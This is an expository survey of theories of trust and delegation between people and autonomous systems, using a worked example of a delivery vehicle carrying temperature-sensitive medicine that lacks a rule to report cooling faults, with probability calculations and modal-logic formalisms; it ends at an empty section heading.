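# Trust and delegation between people and autonomous systems, and what the trustee knows of its responsibilities

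## What it means to hand a task to another on trust

Delegation means leaving an action to another party as part of one's own plan. A supervisor delegates when she lets an employee handle an important account, a car owner when he leaves a repair to a mechanic, and a software agent when it passes part of a job to another program. The delegating party can seldom watch or control everything that follows, and it bears the loss if things go wrong. Trust is the attitude that makes it willing to go ahead anyway. Management researchers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each built theories of trust, but most of these describe the beliefs of the party that trusts and cover much less of what the trusted party knows about its job, its limits and its duties.

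Suppose a hospital coordinator has to get medicine to a clinic across town, where a patient is due to receive it at three o'clock. The medicine spoils if it gets warm, so she puts it in the cooled compartment of an autonomous delivery vehicle, enters the clinic's address and goes back to her other work. The hospital's rules require whoever carries the medicine to report a cooling fault at once so that she can send a replacement, but the vehicle may not have been given this rule. If it hasn't, and the cooling fails halfway, the vehicle will deliver spoiled medicine to the right address on time, and the clinic will get no warning.

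### Trustor, trustee and task

The coordinator is the trustor, the party that hands over the task and bears the risk. Other writers call this party the truster, delegator, principal or client. The vehicle is the trustee, the party that is to carry out the task, also called the delegatee, contractor or agent. Neither role requires a human. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), a paper on connected devices that exchange services, uses both terms for machines. Its account of the risk also applies to the medicine. The trustee is outside the trustor's direct control, so it may fail to act, act without producing the desired result, or do damage.

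Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that should result from it. They write Delegates(A, B, τ) for "A delegates τ to B". In the medicine case, α is the drive across town and g is a usable dose at the clinic. The distinction matters because the vehicle can complete the drive without delivering a usable dose.

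Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation broadly. A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in its own plan, even if B doesn't know this. In weak delegation, A makes no request or agreement, but expects B to do the action anyway and plans around it. In strict delegation, A asks, and B knows that A is relying on it and accepts. Longin and Nguyen use the word more narrowly in *Delegation as a communicative act*. For them, the delegator must intend to tell the other party about the reliance and must have the power to give that party a permission or an obligation. The broad sense is the better starting point here because it leaves open how much the trustee has to know.

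Reliance involves less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whether or not it has any view of the matter, as people do with bridges and thermostats. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) traces the usual philosophical distinction to Annette Baier: we are disappointed when something we merely rely on fails, but we may feel betrayed when someone we trust fails us. It is unclear whether we trust the delivery vehicle or merely rely on it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports an open dispute over whether the concept of trust applies to AI systems. Some writers hold that it cannot, because these systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. Others adapt philosophical theories of trust to fit them, or treat trust in AI as a separate kind.

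### Authority and responsibilities

Handing over a task usually changes both the trustee's authority, which is what it may do in carrying out the task, and its responsibilities, which are what it must do, report and answer for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation is more than dividing a job into parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

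Delegation can create a permission or an obligation, and Longin and Nguyen give an example of each. A mechanic has no permission to work on a car until the owner delegates the repair, and the owner can give that permission because the car is his. When a company president sends an employee to a meeting with journalists, the president creates an obligation that the employee cannot refuse.

A trustee's authority does not depend on what the trustee believes about it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents that act for a principal, defines authority as the set of behaviours that the principal's mandate and the chain of delegation allow, regardless of the agent's own policy. An agent therefore violates its authority only by stepping outside it, not by performing poorly within it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose owner,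 Alice, lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses at the end of that period, but a separate record establishes Alice as the accountable owner. Duties and permissions also do not always match. For example, the delivery vehicle might have a duty to keep the medicine cold but no authority to turn back for a fresh box.

### Trust as an attitude, delegation as an act

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", which is one of the most widely cited definitions and comes from management research. The trustor is willing because she expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. Many philosophers would dispute that monitoring makes no difference. Baltes and colleagues describe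 the view that a party under observation can disappoint the observer but cannot betray her. These philosophers would not call it trust if the coordinator watched a live temperature reading for the whole trip, although Mayer and colleagues' definition allows it.

In the 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, trust depends on how the trustor perceives the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means the skills the particular task needs. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee seems to want to do the trustor good, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Trust also depends on the trustor's own propensity to trust, since some people trust more readily than others before they know anything about the other party. One limit that Mayer and colleagues list is that their model covers trust in only one direction,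 from trustor to trustee.

Being willing to take a risk doesn't expose a person to it until she acts. Mayer and colleagues therefore separate trust from the act it may lead to, which they call risk taking in relationship. The trustor weighs her trust against the perceived risk of the situation and acts if the trust is greater. The same level of trust can thus lead to different acts. For example, the coordinator might send a routine vaccine by the vehicle but carry the only dose of a rare drug herself. Researchers can measure willingness with a survey, but they have to observe behaviour to measure risk taking. Close monitoring by the trustor is a sign that she is taking little risk.

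Lee and See (2004) extended this work to machines in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or an automatic system. They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so an operator can trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it. Operators can also rely on a machine for more than it can do. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

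Benevolence is hard to attribute to a machine because it seems to require intentions. As McGrath, Duenser and colleagues explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), Lee and See therefore replaced the perceptions of ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose, respectively. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably, and process is whether its way of working suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, so the good will in the model is theirs.

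Lee and See also found that the relationship between people and machines lacks a symmetry that exists between people. Two people are each aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and how others see a person affects what that person does. Lee and See's examples were autopilots and process controllers, though, so the point may not apply to systems that can read an instruction and answer it.

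Researchers do not always distinguish trust as an attitude from delegation as an act. Engineers often do. For example, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) treats trust as the extent of a supervisor's willingness to delegate responsibility. But *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) describes trust in automation as the delegation of responsibility itself, together with a willingness to accept risk. Baltes and colleagues found that some studies of coding assistants equate trust with the rate at which developers accept generated code. They object that many developers adopt these tools despite distrusting their accuracy, and that time pressure can also affect acceptance. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) measures trust and delegation separately. It also proposes a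 further step from the delegation people intend to the delegation they enact, which is the observable shift of responsibility during the work.

The objection seems right. It also means that a trustee cannot conclude from receiving a task alone that the trustor thinks well of it, since the coordinator may have had no other vehicle available.

### What the trustee may or may not know

McGrath and colleagues set seven established definitions of trust side by side and found that they tend to converge on five features: an expectation, about a specific party, concerning its future actions, with a good outcome for the trustor, in a situation of risk. None of the seven requires the trustee to know anything about the arrangement. Yet there are four different things it may or may not know, and the vehicle can lack any one of them while it has the other three. (For a machine, "know" need mean no more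 than that the system holds the information and uses it in selecting its actions. Whether a machine can know a duty in any fuller sense is in dispute.)

- It may not know what outcome the trustor wants. Suppose the vehicle has an accurate estimate of its range and cooling, has the rule about faults, and has a record that the clinic is counting on it, but nobody entered the three o'clock deadline. It takes a slow route to save its battery and arrives at four.
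- It may not know what it is able to do. Here the deadline and the rule are in place, but the range estimate leaves out the power that the cooling unit draws. The vehicle accepts a trip that it cannot finish.
- It may not know its responsibilities and authority. This is the original case: the vehicle registers the rising temperature and drives on, because it has no rule about reporting. A gap in authority works in the same way, for example if the vehicle has no information about who may open the compartment and releases the box to the first person at the door.
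- It may not know that someone relies on it, which management researchers discuss as felt trust. Suppose the schedule lists the trip as a test run with a dummy load. The address, deadline and reporting rule all apply to test runs too, and the range estimate is sound. But when a road closes and the vehicle has to give way to another delivery, nothing in its data shows that a patient is waiting.

A capable enough trustee might infer from the desired outcome that someone would want to hear about a cooling fault. But it would be guessing that it had a duty to report the fault, and it might still not know whom to tell or how soon.

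Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions for strict delegation cover much of this. After an agreement, both parties believe, among other things, that A wants the result, that B is able to achieve it, that A means to achieve it through B, and that B has committed to A to do so. That commitment to the task is the only responsibility listed. The conditions don't cover what B may do along the way or what B must report, so an agreement could meet all of them and the cooling fault could still go unreported.

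A good record does not settle the matter either. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, points out that the quality of an agent's output, which reflects its ability, may not match its respect for the limits of its authorisation, which reflects its integrity. A hundred punctual deliveries without a cooling fault would not show the coordinator whether the vehicle has the reporting rule, and she could trust it just as much if it did not.

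### The question that divides the four views

There are four main answers to whether a model of trust and delegation must include the trustee's own view of its task and duties, and if so, in what form.

- On the judgement view, the trustee's view appears only as something the trustor estimates, and trust consists of the trustor's beliefs that the trustee is able and willing, which *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* turns into a degree of trust.
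- On the checking view, what the trustee can do, knows and has committed itself to are present facts for the trustor to verify, and *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023) gives the name "actual trust" to trust that rests on verified ability and commitment.
- On the agreement view, the trustee's knowledge and acceptance are part of the delegation itself, as in the strict delegation of Falcone and Castelfranchi.
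- On the limits-and-records view, a machine needs no view of its duties, because people can restrict what it may do, log what it does and hold a responsible person to account.

Defenders of each view would treat the missing rule about cooling faults differently. Those who hold the judgement view would say the coordinator misjudged the vehicle, and those who hold the checking view would say she failed to verify that it would report a fault. Defenders of the agreement view would object that the vehicle never accepted a duty to report. On the limits-and-records view, the remedy is an alarm wired to the temperature sensor, which would alert the coordinator whatever the vehicle knew.

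## Trust as the trustor's judgement of the trustee

The trustor decides whether to delegate, and she has to base that decision on what she believes at the time. When the hospital coordinator loads the medicine into the vehicle, a fact about the vehicle can affect her choice only if she has some belief about it. Defenders of the judgement view therefore build their models from the trustor's beliefs, which may include beliefs about what the trustee knows. The view also applies when people rely on tools, on strangers who are unaware of it, or on programs that hold no information about them, because the trustor has beliefs in all these cases even if the trustee has none. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, apply the concept to instruments and technologies as well as to people.

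### From one probability to a set of beliefs

The simplest version of this view treats trust as a probability. The sociologist Diego Gambetta wrote in 1988 that we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with him. The probability is subjective because it measures how strongly the trustor expects the action, so two people may reasonably differ. Trust has a similar meaning in the economic theory that Furlong describes, in which people try to save on the cost of information and can attach a probability to any future event. That probability already takes into account every belief that bears on the decision.

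This definition makes the word "trust" look unnecessary. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that describing a commercial risk as a matter of trust adds nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability, but they argue that it is more than that, because the trustor must base the probability on something. Their example is an anxious father whose daughter is going out with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals, rather than for the probability that the boy will assault her. He has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that starts from the probability cannot explain why the first kind of information should change it and the second should not.

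Castelfranchi and Falcone instead treat trust as a set of beliefs held by a trustor who has a goal. The coordinator must believe that the vehicle can deliver the medicine (competence) and that it will do so (disposition). She must also believe that she needs the vehicle, or at least does better with it (dependence), and that the medicine will arrive as a result (fulfilment). If the trustee has goals and beliefs of its own, the trustor must also believe that it has decided to act (willingness), that it will not change its mind on the way (persistence), and that it knows it can do the task (self-confidence).

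Self-confidence is the only item on this list that concerns the trustee's knowledge, specifically of its own ability. The trustor does not need to believe anything about whether the trustee knows its duties or the limits of its authority.

Another definition from the same period does require the trustee to know something. The economist Michael Bacharach and Gambetta held that a person trusts someone to do a thing only if her reliance gives him a selfish reason to fail and both of them know that she will regret relying on him if he does. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to the selfish reason, since being relied on can equally give the trustee a reason to perform or a chance to show his skill. Their objection doesn't apply to the shared knowledge of the stakes, but their own list includes no similar condition.

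Success also depends on opportunity, meaning outside conditions such as open roads and the absence of interference. Castelfranchi and Falcone call confidence in the trustee's own powers "internal trust", and confidence in the circumstances "external trust". A trustor may judge two tasks equally likely to succeed overall and still delegate only one. For example, she might send someone she trusts completely on a nearly impossible errand, but refuse to give an easy one to someone she doubts.

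### Weak, mild and strict delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as the mental counterpart of delegation, and delegation in their broad sense can exist in only one party's mind. Slides for the talk *Delegation and mental states* list the three kinds of delegation in their theory: weak, mild and strict.

The coordinator delegates weakly if the vehicle's daily round already passes the clinic and she puts the medicine in the compartment with the other boxes. Falcone and Castelfranchi give six conditions for weak delegation. The trustor has the result as a goal, believes that the other party can achieve it, believes that it will do so in time, and prefers to get the result that way. These four conditions make up her trust. The remaining two make up her decision to rely on the other party. She makes it her goal that the other party achieve the result, and she aims not to do the job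 herself. All six describe the trustor's mind, and the other party "can be unaware", as Castelfranchi writes in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*.

In mild delegation, the trustor acts to bring about the trustee's action, but the two still have no agreement. For example, the coordinator might add a routine parcel for the clinic to the vehicle's queue so that the vehicle goes there at the right hour, and load the medicine beside the parcel. Only strict delegation requires the trustee's acceptance and commitment.

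Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in a paper also titled *Delegation and mental states*, turned two of these ideas into formal logic. They use an operator for "agent j sees to it that φ", where φ is a statement about the world. What they call passive delegation corresponds to the weak kind, and the slides illustrate it with Gabriela, who expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom. Agent i passively delegates φ to j when three things hold:

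- i wants j to see to it that φ;
- i does not believe that φ is already true;
- as far as i believes, j may see to it whatever i does now.

Active delegation is close to the mild kind. The first two conditions stay the same, but i now believes that j will not act unless i intervenes, and does not believe that φ will come about whatever j does. Lorini and colleagues prove that active delegation implies that i intends j to see to it that φ, whereas passive delegation implies that i has no such intention. Every condition in both definitions concerns what i believes or wants, so j's beliefs can change without affecting whether i has delegated.

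This seems right for weak delegation, since a theory that required the trustee to know of the delegation would imply that Gabriela is not counting on her flatmate. But Castelfranchi also distinguishes this basic notion from the one that organisations use, in which the delegator hands over resources and some responsibility or duty along with the task. The coordinator's reporting rule is such a duty, and a vehicle that is unaware of the delegation can hardly know it has that duty.

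### The degree of trust and the decision to delegate

Castelfranchi and Falcone measure trust by how certain the trustor is of her beliefs. For trustor X, trustee Y and task τ, the degree of trust is a number between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = certainty of opportunity × certainty of ability × certainty that Y will do it

If the trustee Y has intentions, the last factor is the certainty that Y intends the action multiplied by the certainty that Y will persist in it. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent.

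Suppose the coordinator puts the chance that conditions allow the trip at 0.95, and the chance that the vehicle is able to complete it at 0.9. She puts the vehicle's willingness at 0.8, where willingness can mean that it adds the trip to its schedule and does not drop it for another delivery. Her degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684.

Whether that is enough depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Under Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule, the trustor should delegate when the risk she accepts in case of failure is smaller than the utility she expects from success. They note that a full calculation must also include her alternatives. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 100, a failed one −200, and keeping the task 0. The expected gain is 0.684 × 100 = 68.4 and the expected loss is 0.316 × 200 = 63.2, so delegating is worth 5.2 and she should send the vehicle. With these stakes, delegating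 is better than keeping the task only if the success rate is above two thirds.

Castelfranchi and Falcone add a threshold of acceptable damage to the expected-value calculation, because some losses are too great for a trustor to risk, however unlikely they are. If the coordinator will not risk any loss above 150, she keeps the medicine even when she is 99% sure of the vehicle.

The result also depends on the assumption that the vehicle's ability and willingness are independent. Suppose a weak battery causes both of the vehicle's faults, so that every trip it cannot finish is one it would have dropped from its schedule. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 then counts the battery twice. The chance that the vehicle is both able and willing is 0.8, not 0.72, so the degree of trust rises to 0.76 and delegating is worth 28.

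### A vehicle that does not know the reporting rule

Now suppose that the coordinator's three figures leave out cooling faults, which occur on 10% of trips, independently of everything else, and ruin the medicine. If the vehicle reports the fault, a replacement reaches the clinic in time, with no loss. A vehicle with the reporting rule therefore still succeeds with probability 0.684. A vehicle without it can succeed only when there is no fault, so its probability of success is 0.684 × 0.9 = 0.6156. The expected gain falls to 61.56 and the expected loss rises to 76.88. Delegating is then worth minus 15.32, so the coordinator should keep the task, even though the vehicle is as able and as willing as before.

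A defender of the judgement view can reply that the coordinator's estimate was wrong and that she can correct it without any new theory. A vehicle that doesn't report cooling faults is less able to get usable medicine to the clinic, so its ability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the product is 0.6156. This works as an account of her choice between sending the vehicle and keeping the task, because she can include any effect of the trustee's ignorance on the outcome in the probability, which then gives the correct decision.

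The coordinator may have more than two options, however. She could also try to improve the vehicle's chances, and for that she has to know why they are low. Four different problems lead to the same degree of trust:

| What lowers the success rate | Calculation | Degree of trust | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle breaks down more often | 0.95 × 0.81 × 0.8 | 0.6156 | Repair it or hire a better one |
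| It gives way to other deliveries more often | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.72 | 0.6156 | Raise the priority of the trip |
| Roads close more often | 0.855 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.6156 | Change the route or the hour |
| It does not report cooling faults | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.6156 | Give it the reporting rule |

If the coordinator has recorded the vehicle's ignorance of the rule as low ability, she will probably look for a better vehicle. Suppose she finds one that is able to complete 99% of its trips but has the same cooling unit and also lacks the rule. Its chance of success is about 0.677, and delegating to it is worth about 3.1. Giving the old vehicle the rule brings the value of delegating to it back to 5.2 and may take one line of configuration.

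Castelfranchi and Falcone would accept much of this criticism, since they also object to reducing trust to a probability. In their theory, a trustor who doubts the circumstances should set up safeguards and prevent interference, while one who doubts the trustee should work on its motivation, competence, self-confidence or beliefs. Telling the vehicle about the rule would be a way of working on its beliefs. The coordinator can therefore stay within the theory by adding a separate belief about whether the vehicle has the rule. If q is her probability that it does, the chance of success is 0.684 × (0.9 + 0.1q). This passes two thirds when q is about 0.75, so she should delegate only if she is at least 75% sure that the vehicle has the rule.

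She could also ask before deciding. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a trustor should stop gathering evidence when the drawbacks of gathering more would outweigh its value. In the example, delegating without asking is worth about −5.1 at q = 0.5, so she would keep the task and get 0. If she asks first and delegates only when the answer is yes, she can expect 0.5 × 5.2 = 2.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as it reduces her payoff by less than 2.6.

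This is a good defence, but it works only if the coordinator has thought of the rule. If she hasn't, her degree of trust stays at 0.684 and she sends the vehicle. Castelfranchi and Falcone would call this over-confidence, because the actual risk is greater than the risk she perceives. That describes her mistake fairly, but nothing on their list of beliefs would have led her to look for it.

In later work in the same tradition, *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues start from trust as a relation among the trustor, the trustee, the context, the task and the trustor's goal. They note that the agents' beliefs are not variables in this relation. To make those beliefs explicit, they programmed a small humanoid robot so that each action is linked to the beliefs it requires. For instance, before walking ahead with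 a box, the robot compares its battery level with a limit, and if the level is too low, it says so and asks to recharge. The delivery vehicle lacks a rule very much like this one. Castelfranchi and colleagues expect people to trust a robot more if it can explain its failures. Their demonstration does not test this, because they wrote the human's command into the code.

### Keeping the beliefs separate in a logic

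Some researchers represent trust without numbers because of the limits of a single number. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues argue that numerical representations of trust and reputation lose important properties of both, and they build a qualitative logic from elements such as goals and capabilities. In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini use a logic of beliefs and actions to represent what the trustor expects of the trustee's opportunity, skills, abilities and willingness. Their logic also includes a comparative notion of trust.

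*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, by Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, combines probabilities with separate beliefs about the trustee. It defines a logic called PRTL\*, which extends an existing logic for statements such as "with probability at least 0.9, the agent will eventually complete the task". PRTL\* adds operators for belief, goal, intention and capability, and uses these to define operators for trust. Competence trust means that agent A believes agent B is able to complete the task, and disposition trust means that A believes B is willing to. Dependence trust means that A believes it needs B for the task, or at least does better by relying on B. A formula can state, for example, that A will eventually trust B with probability at least p to behave in a way that gets the task done.

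The models behind the logic are games in which several agents act and chance helps determine what happens next. In a simple investment game, Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests with him, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, then either split the money equally or keep it all. If both players care only about money, Alice does best not to invest, because Bob would keep everything. But Alice may think that Bob has other motives. Each agent in the model has a set of goals and an intention, and the other agents assign probabilities to what these are. Suppose Alice believes there is a 0.7 probability that Bob intends to share and a 0.3 probability that he intends to keep the money. Her degree of trust that he will share is the expected value under these beliefs, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Investing then brings her 14 dollars on average, compared with the 10 she has.

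A designer would like a program that determines whether a given trust formula is true of a model of this kind, which is called model checking. Huang and colleagues show that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and every formula. An agent's beliefs may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the program would have to examine a structure that branches infinitely. Huang and colleagues also identify restricted versions of the logic and the models for which algorithms exist, some of them efficient.

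These models are useful for the missing rule because they give the trustee a mental state of its own. Bob intends either to share or to keep, regardless of what Alice believes, so a modeller can compare her trust with the facts. But the trust operators still consist of the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's ability and willingness. To represent the vehicle's ignorance of its duty, a designer would have to add a statement about the duty and a belief about whether the vehicle has it, just as the coordinator had to add q.

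### Trust as a record of past successes

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, Taddeo objects that earlier definitions, including those of Gambetta and of Castelfranchi and Falcone, cover only the trustor's beliefs. She studies e-trust, or trust in digital settings, particularly between artificial agents in a distributed system. These agents have no feelings or mental states, and she assumes that they choose rationally. They assess a possible trustee by the ratio of its successful actions to all the actions it has performed towards a similar goal, and count it as trustworthy if the ratio is above a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that relying on the trustee is better than doing the job alone.

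An agent without a record can still take part in an exchange, but Taddeo would not call that e-trust. She compares such agents to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who deal with each other before they trust each other. The record can come from dealings with other trustors, since agents can share their ratings, but it must concern the same kind of goal. A vehicle's record with ordinary parcels would not establish its trustworthiness for medicine that has to stay cold.

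Taddeo defines e-trust as a property of a relation between two agents. For example, she writes agent A's purchase of goods g from agent B as P(A, B, g), and the presence of trust in that purchase as T(P(A, B, g)). The purchase has this property when A has chosen B for its trustworthiness and can therefore reach its goal with less effort and commitment. In practice, A no longer needs to supervise B.

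A record has an advantage over a list of beliefs because it reflects the effects of the trustee's ignorance even if nobody has thought of the cause. In the medicine example, the break-even rate of two thirds can serve as the threshold. Over many trips, a vehicle with the reporting rule succeeds about 68% of the time and passes, while one without it succeeds about 62% of the time and fails. But the trustors need a long record to see the difference. In 100 trips the expected numbers of successes are 68 and 62, and chance typically moves such a count by about five either way. Meanwhile, patients go without usable medicine. The ratio also has the same limitation as the single degree of trust, because the trustors cannot tell from a low score whether to replace the vehicle or give it a rule. And if the vehicle without the rule scores well early on, the agents that trust it will stop supervising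 it, although supervision would have exposed the unreported faults.

### Computational trust without a trustee's view

Two recent logics deal with computational trust, the trust someone places in a program to do a given job. Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, analyses it through what the trustor knows. Agent a trusts program t with a task when a knows that there is a justification for the claim that t does the task. The justification is evidence of the kind a court might consider and need not be a mathematical proof. Trust can therefore change with the way a program is presented. A person may trust software from the official website and distrust a pirated copy, even if the code is the same. The formulas represent the trustor's knowledge with an operator, K, with the subscript a. They represent the program as a term in lambda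 calculus, a formal language for computations, and Genco does not treat the program as having knowledge.

Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, uses still fewer elements. His basic statement is t : Tφ, which means that program t is trusted to perform its task according to the specification φ. The shorter form Tφ means only that φ is trusted. Pezlar contrasts the operator T, which takes one argument, with an earlier operator by Singh that takes four.

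Two rules give T its meaning. The first is that if someone can verify φ, then φ is trusted, which Pezlar sums up as the principle that trust has to be earned. The second is that if φ is trusted, and ψ would be trusted on the assumption that φ has a verification, then ψ is also trusted. People can therefore build new trusted programs on older ones without repeating the original tests. One cannot infer φ from Tφ, because trust and verification would then be the same thing, and trust could never be misplaced.

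The short form Tφ has no symbol for a trustor or trustee. The full form names the program as t, which stands for a piece of code and, in Pezlar's approach, also for a proof that the specification can be met. The notation cannot express that t has information about its task, has accepted the task, or lacks a rule that it needs. Pezlar deliberately keeps it simple, wanting a logic of trust as plain as the standard logics of knowledge and belief. This simplicity suits someone who has to decide which software components to build on.

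The drawback is that everything depends on the specification. Pezlar sets aside hardware failures and faulty input, so the broken cooling unit is outside his logic, but the reporting rule concerns software and could be part of φ. If φ includes it, a verified program will report the fault. If φ requires only that the box reach the clinic by three, the program meets its specification even if the cooling fails and it delivers spoiled medicine without reporting the fault.

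## Trust as a check of what the trustee can do, knows and has committed to

A vehicle with an excellent delivery record may have a nearly empty battery today, so defenders of the checking view want the coordinator to examine its present condition before she hands anything over. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) defines trust in terms of such a check. In this account, a trustor trusts a group of agents (possibly just one) with a task if she can verify that the group has the strategic ability to accomplish it, has the epistemic capacity to do so, and intends to do so. Strategic ability means the group has actions available that would produce the result. Epistemic capacity concerns what the group knows about its own abilities and its situation.

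Akintunde and colleagues call this "actual trust" and contrast it with "typical trust", which rests on past performance. They would still use past performance to narrow the candidates. But they doubt that people judge machines well from experience, citing research in which people overtrusted robots in high-risk situations after seeing them malfunction.

### States that an agent cannot tell apart

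Akintunde and colleagues make "verify" precise using interpreted systems, a standard way of modelling agents with limited information. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information it has at that moment, and a protocol, which lists the actions it may take in each local state. The environment also counts as an agent. A global state combines all the local states, and the agents' actions together determine the next global state.

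Suppose the coordinator's screen shows only that the vehicle is on its way. Her screen, and so her local state, is the same whether the compartment is at 4 °C or 15 °C, so she cannot distinguish these two global states. In an interpreted system, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every global state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The coordinator therefore does not know whether the medicine is cold, but a vehicle whose local state includes a temperature reading does.

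Akintunde and colleagues add intentions to this framework. Each agent publicly declares a set of outcomes that it intends to bring about. The set cannot contain both a statement and its negation, and it stays the same whatever happens. They write T_i(Γ, φ) for "agent i trusts group Γ to bring about φ". This is true in a state q if two conditions hold in every state that i cannot distinguish from q:

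- Γ has a strategy with an action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do;
- φ is among the outcomes that all members of Γ intend.

A trustor may therefore trust a group and stop trusting it when someone joins. For example, if two agents intend φ and a third intends to prevent it, the trustor can trust the pair but not the three together.

The condition on ability is strict. The action has to succeed whatever the other agents do, and the environment is one of those agents, so the coordinator cannot trust the vehicle if even one road closure is possible. In the logic of *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, such a closure would have a probability, but here the modeller must either rule it out or accept the lack of trust.

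### Having a winning action without knowing which it is

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate their definition with the textbook bit transmission problem. A sender must send a bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over an unreliable channel. The receiver's local state is empty until the bit arrives. The sender's local state contains the bit and, later, a record that the receiver's acknowledgement has arrived. The goal is for the receiver to have the bit and the sender to have the acknowledgement. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the sender trusts the receiver to bring this about, because the receiver can send an acknowledgement whichever bit it holds. If the channel always blocks acknowledgements, the sender does not trust the receiver.

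Their positive answer does not quite follow from the definition. Until the acknowledgement comes back, the sender cannot tell whether the bit has arrived. Akintunde and colleagues consider the states in which it has arrived, but the sender must also consider those in which the receiver's state is still empty, and from those the receiver cannot reach the goal in one step. Their answer might hold under a definition that allows strategies of several steps, which they leave for later work.

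A more serious difficulty arises if the task is changed slightly so that the receiver has to display the correct bit immediately, before anything arrives. Displaying 0 succeeds if the bit is 0, and displaying 1 succeeds if it is 1, so the receiver has a winning action in every state. If it has declared that it intends to display the correct bit, the sender trusts it under the definition. But the receiver's local state is empty in both cases, so it can only guess.

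This happens because the definition allows a different strategy for each state and considers only which states the trustor can tell apart, not which states the trustee can. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that they model an agent's knowledge that some strategy is available, and that knowledge of the specific strategy is outside the scope of their work. Their formal definition is therefore weaker than their opening description, which includes the trustee's epistemic capacity.

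Logicians have studied the missing condition under the name "know-how". Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, describe a traveller at a fork with a sign saying that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She knows that she has a strategy for reaching prosperity, since one of the roads goes there, but she does not know how to reach it because she cannot tell which road to take. Extra information may not provide know-how either. In an example from *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), the British know after receiving an intelligence report that they have a strategy for saving a convoy, but they still do not know what it is.

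Naumov and Tao write S_a p for "agent a has a strategy to achieve p" and H_a p for "agent a knows how to achieve p". If K_i means "agent i knows that", the ability condition in actual trust for a single trustee j amounts to K_i S_j φ, which means that the trustor i knows that j has a strategy to achieve φ. A definition that required the trustee to know how to achieve φ would use K_i H_j φ instead.

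An agent knows how to do something only if it has a uniform strategy that succeeds in every state it considers possible. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) defines a strategy as uniform if the agent takes the same action in any two situations it cannot tell apart. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) compares the agent to a poker or bridge player, who needs a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. The receiver in the changed task has no such uniform strategy, because with an empty local state it must display the same bit in both cases.

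The medicine delivery can fail in the same way. Suppose the clinic has a north and a south entrance, and builders have closed one of them today. The vehicle has a working route whichever entrance is open, so the coordinator can trust it under the definition even if neither of them knows which route works. Under the stronger condition, she could not trust it until she found out which entrance was open and told the vehicle, which would be much easier than replacing it.

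According to *Representing Strategies* (2016), a uniform strategy for a group requires each member to know its own part, but not the whole plan. It is not enough for the members to have all the information between them. If the vehicle has only the porter's instructions and the porter has only the vehicle's, together they know the whole plan, but neither can carry out its part.

### A formal model of delivery vehicles

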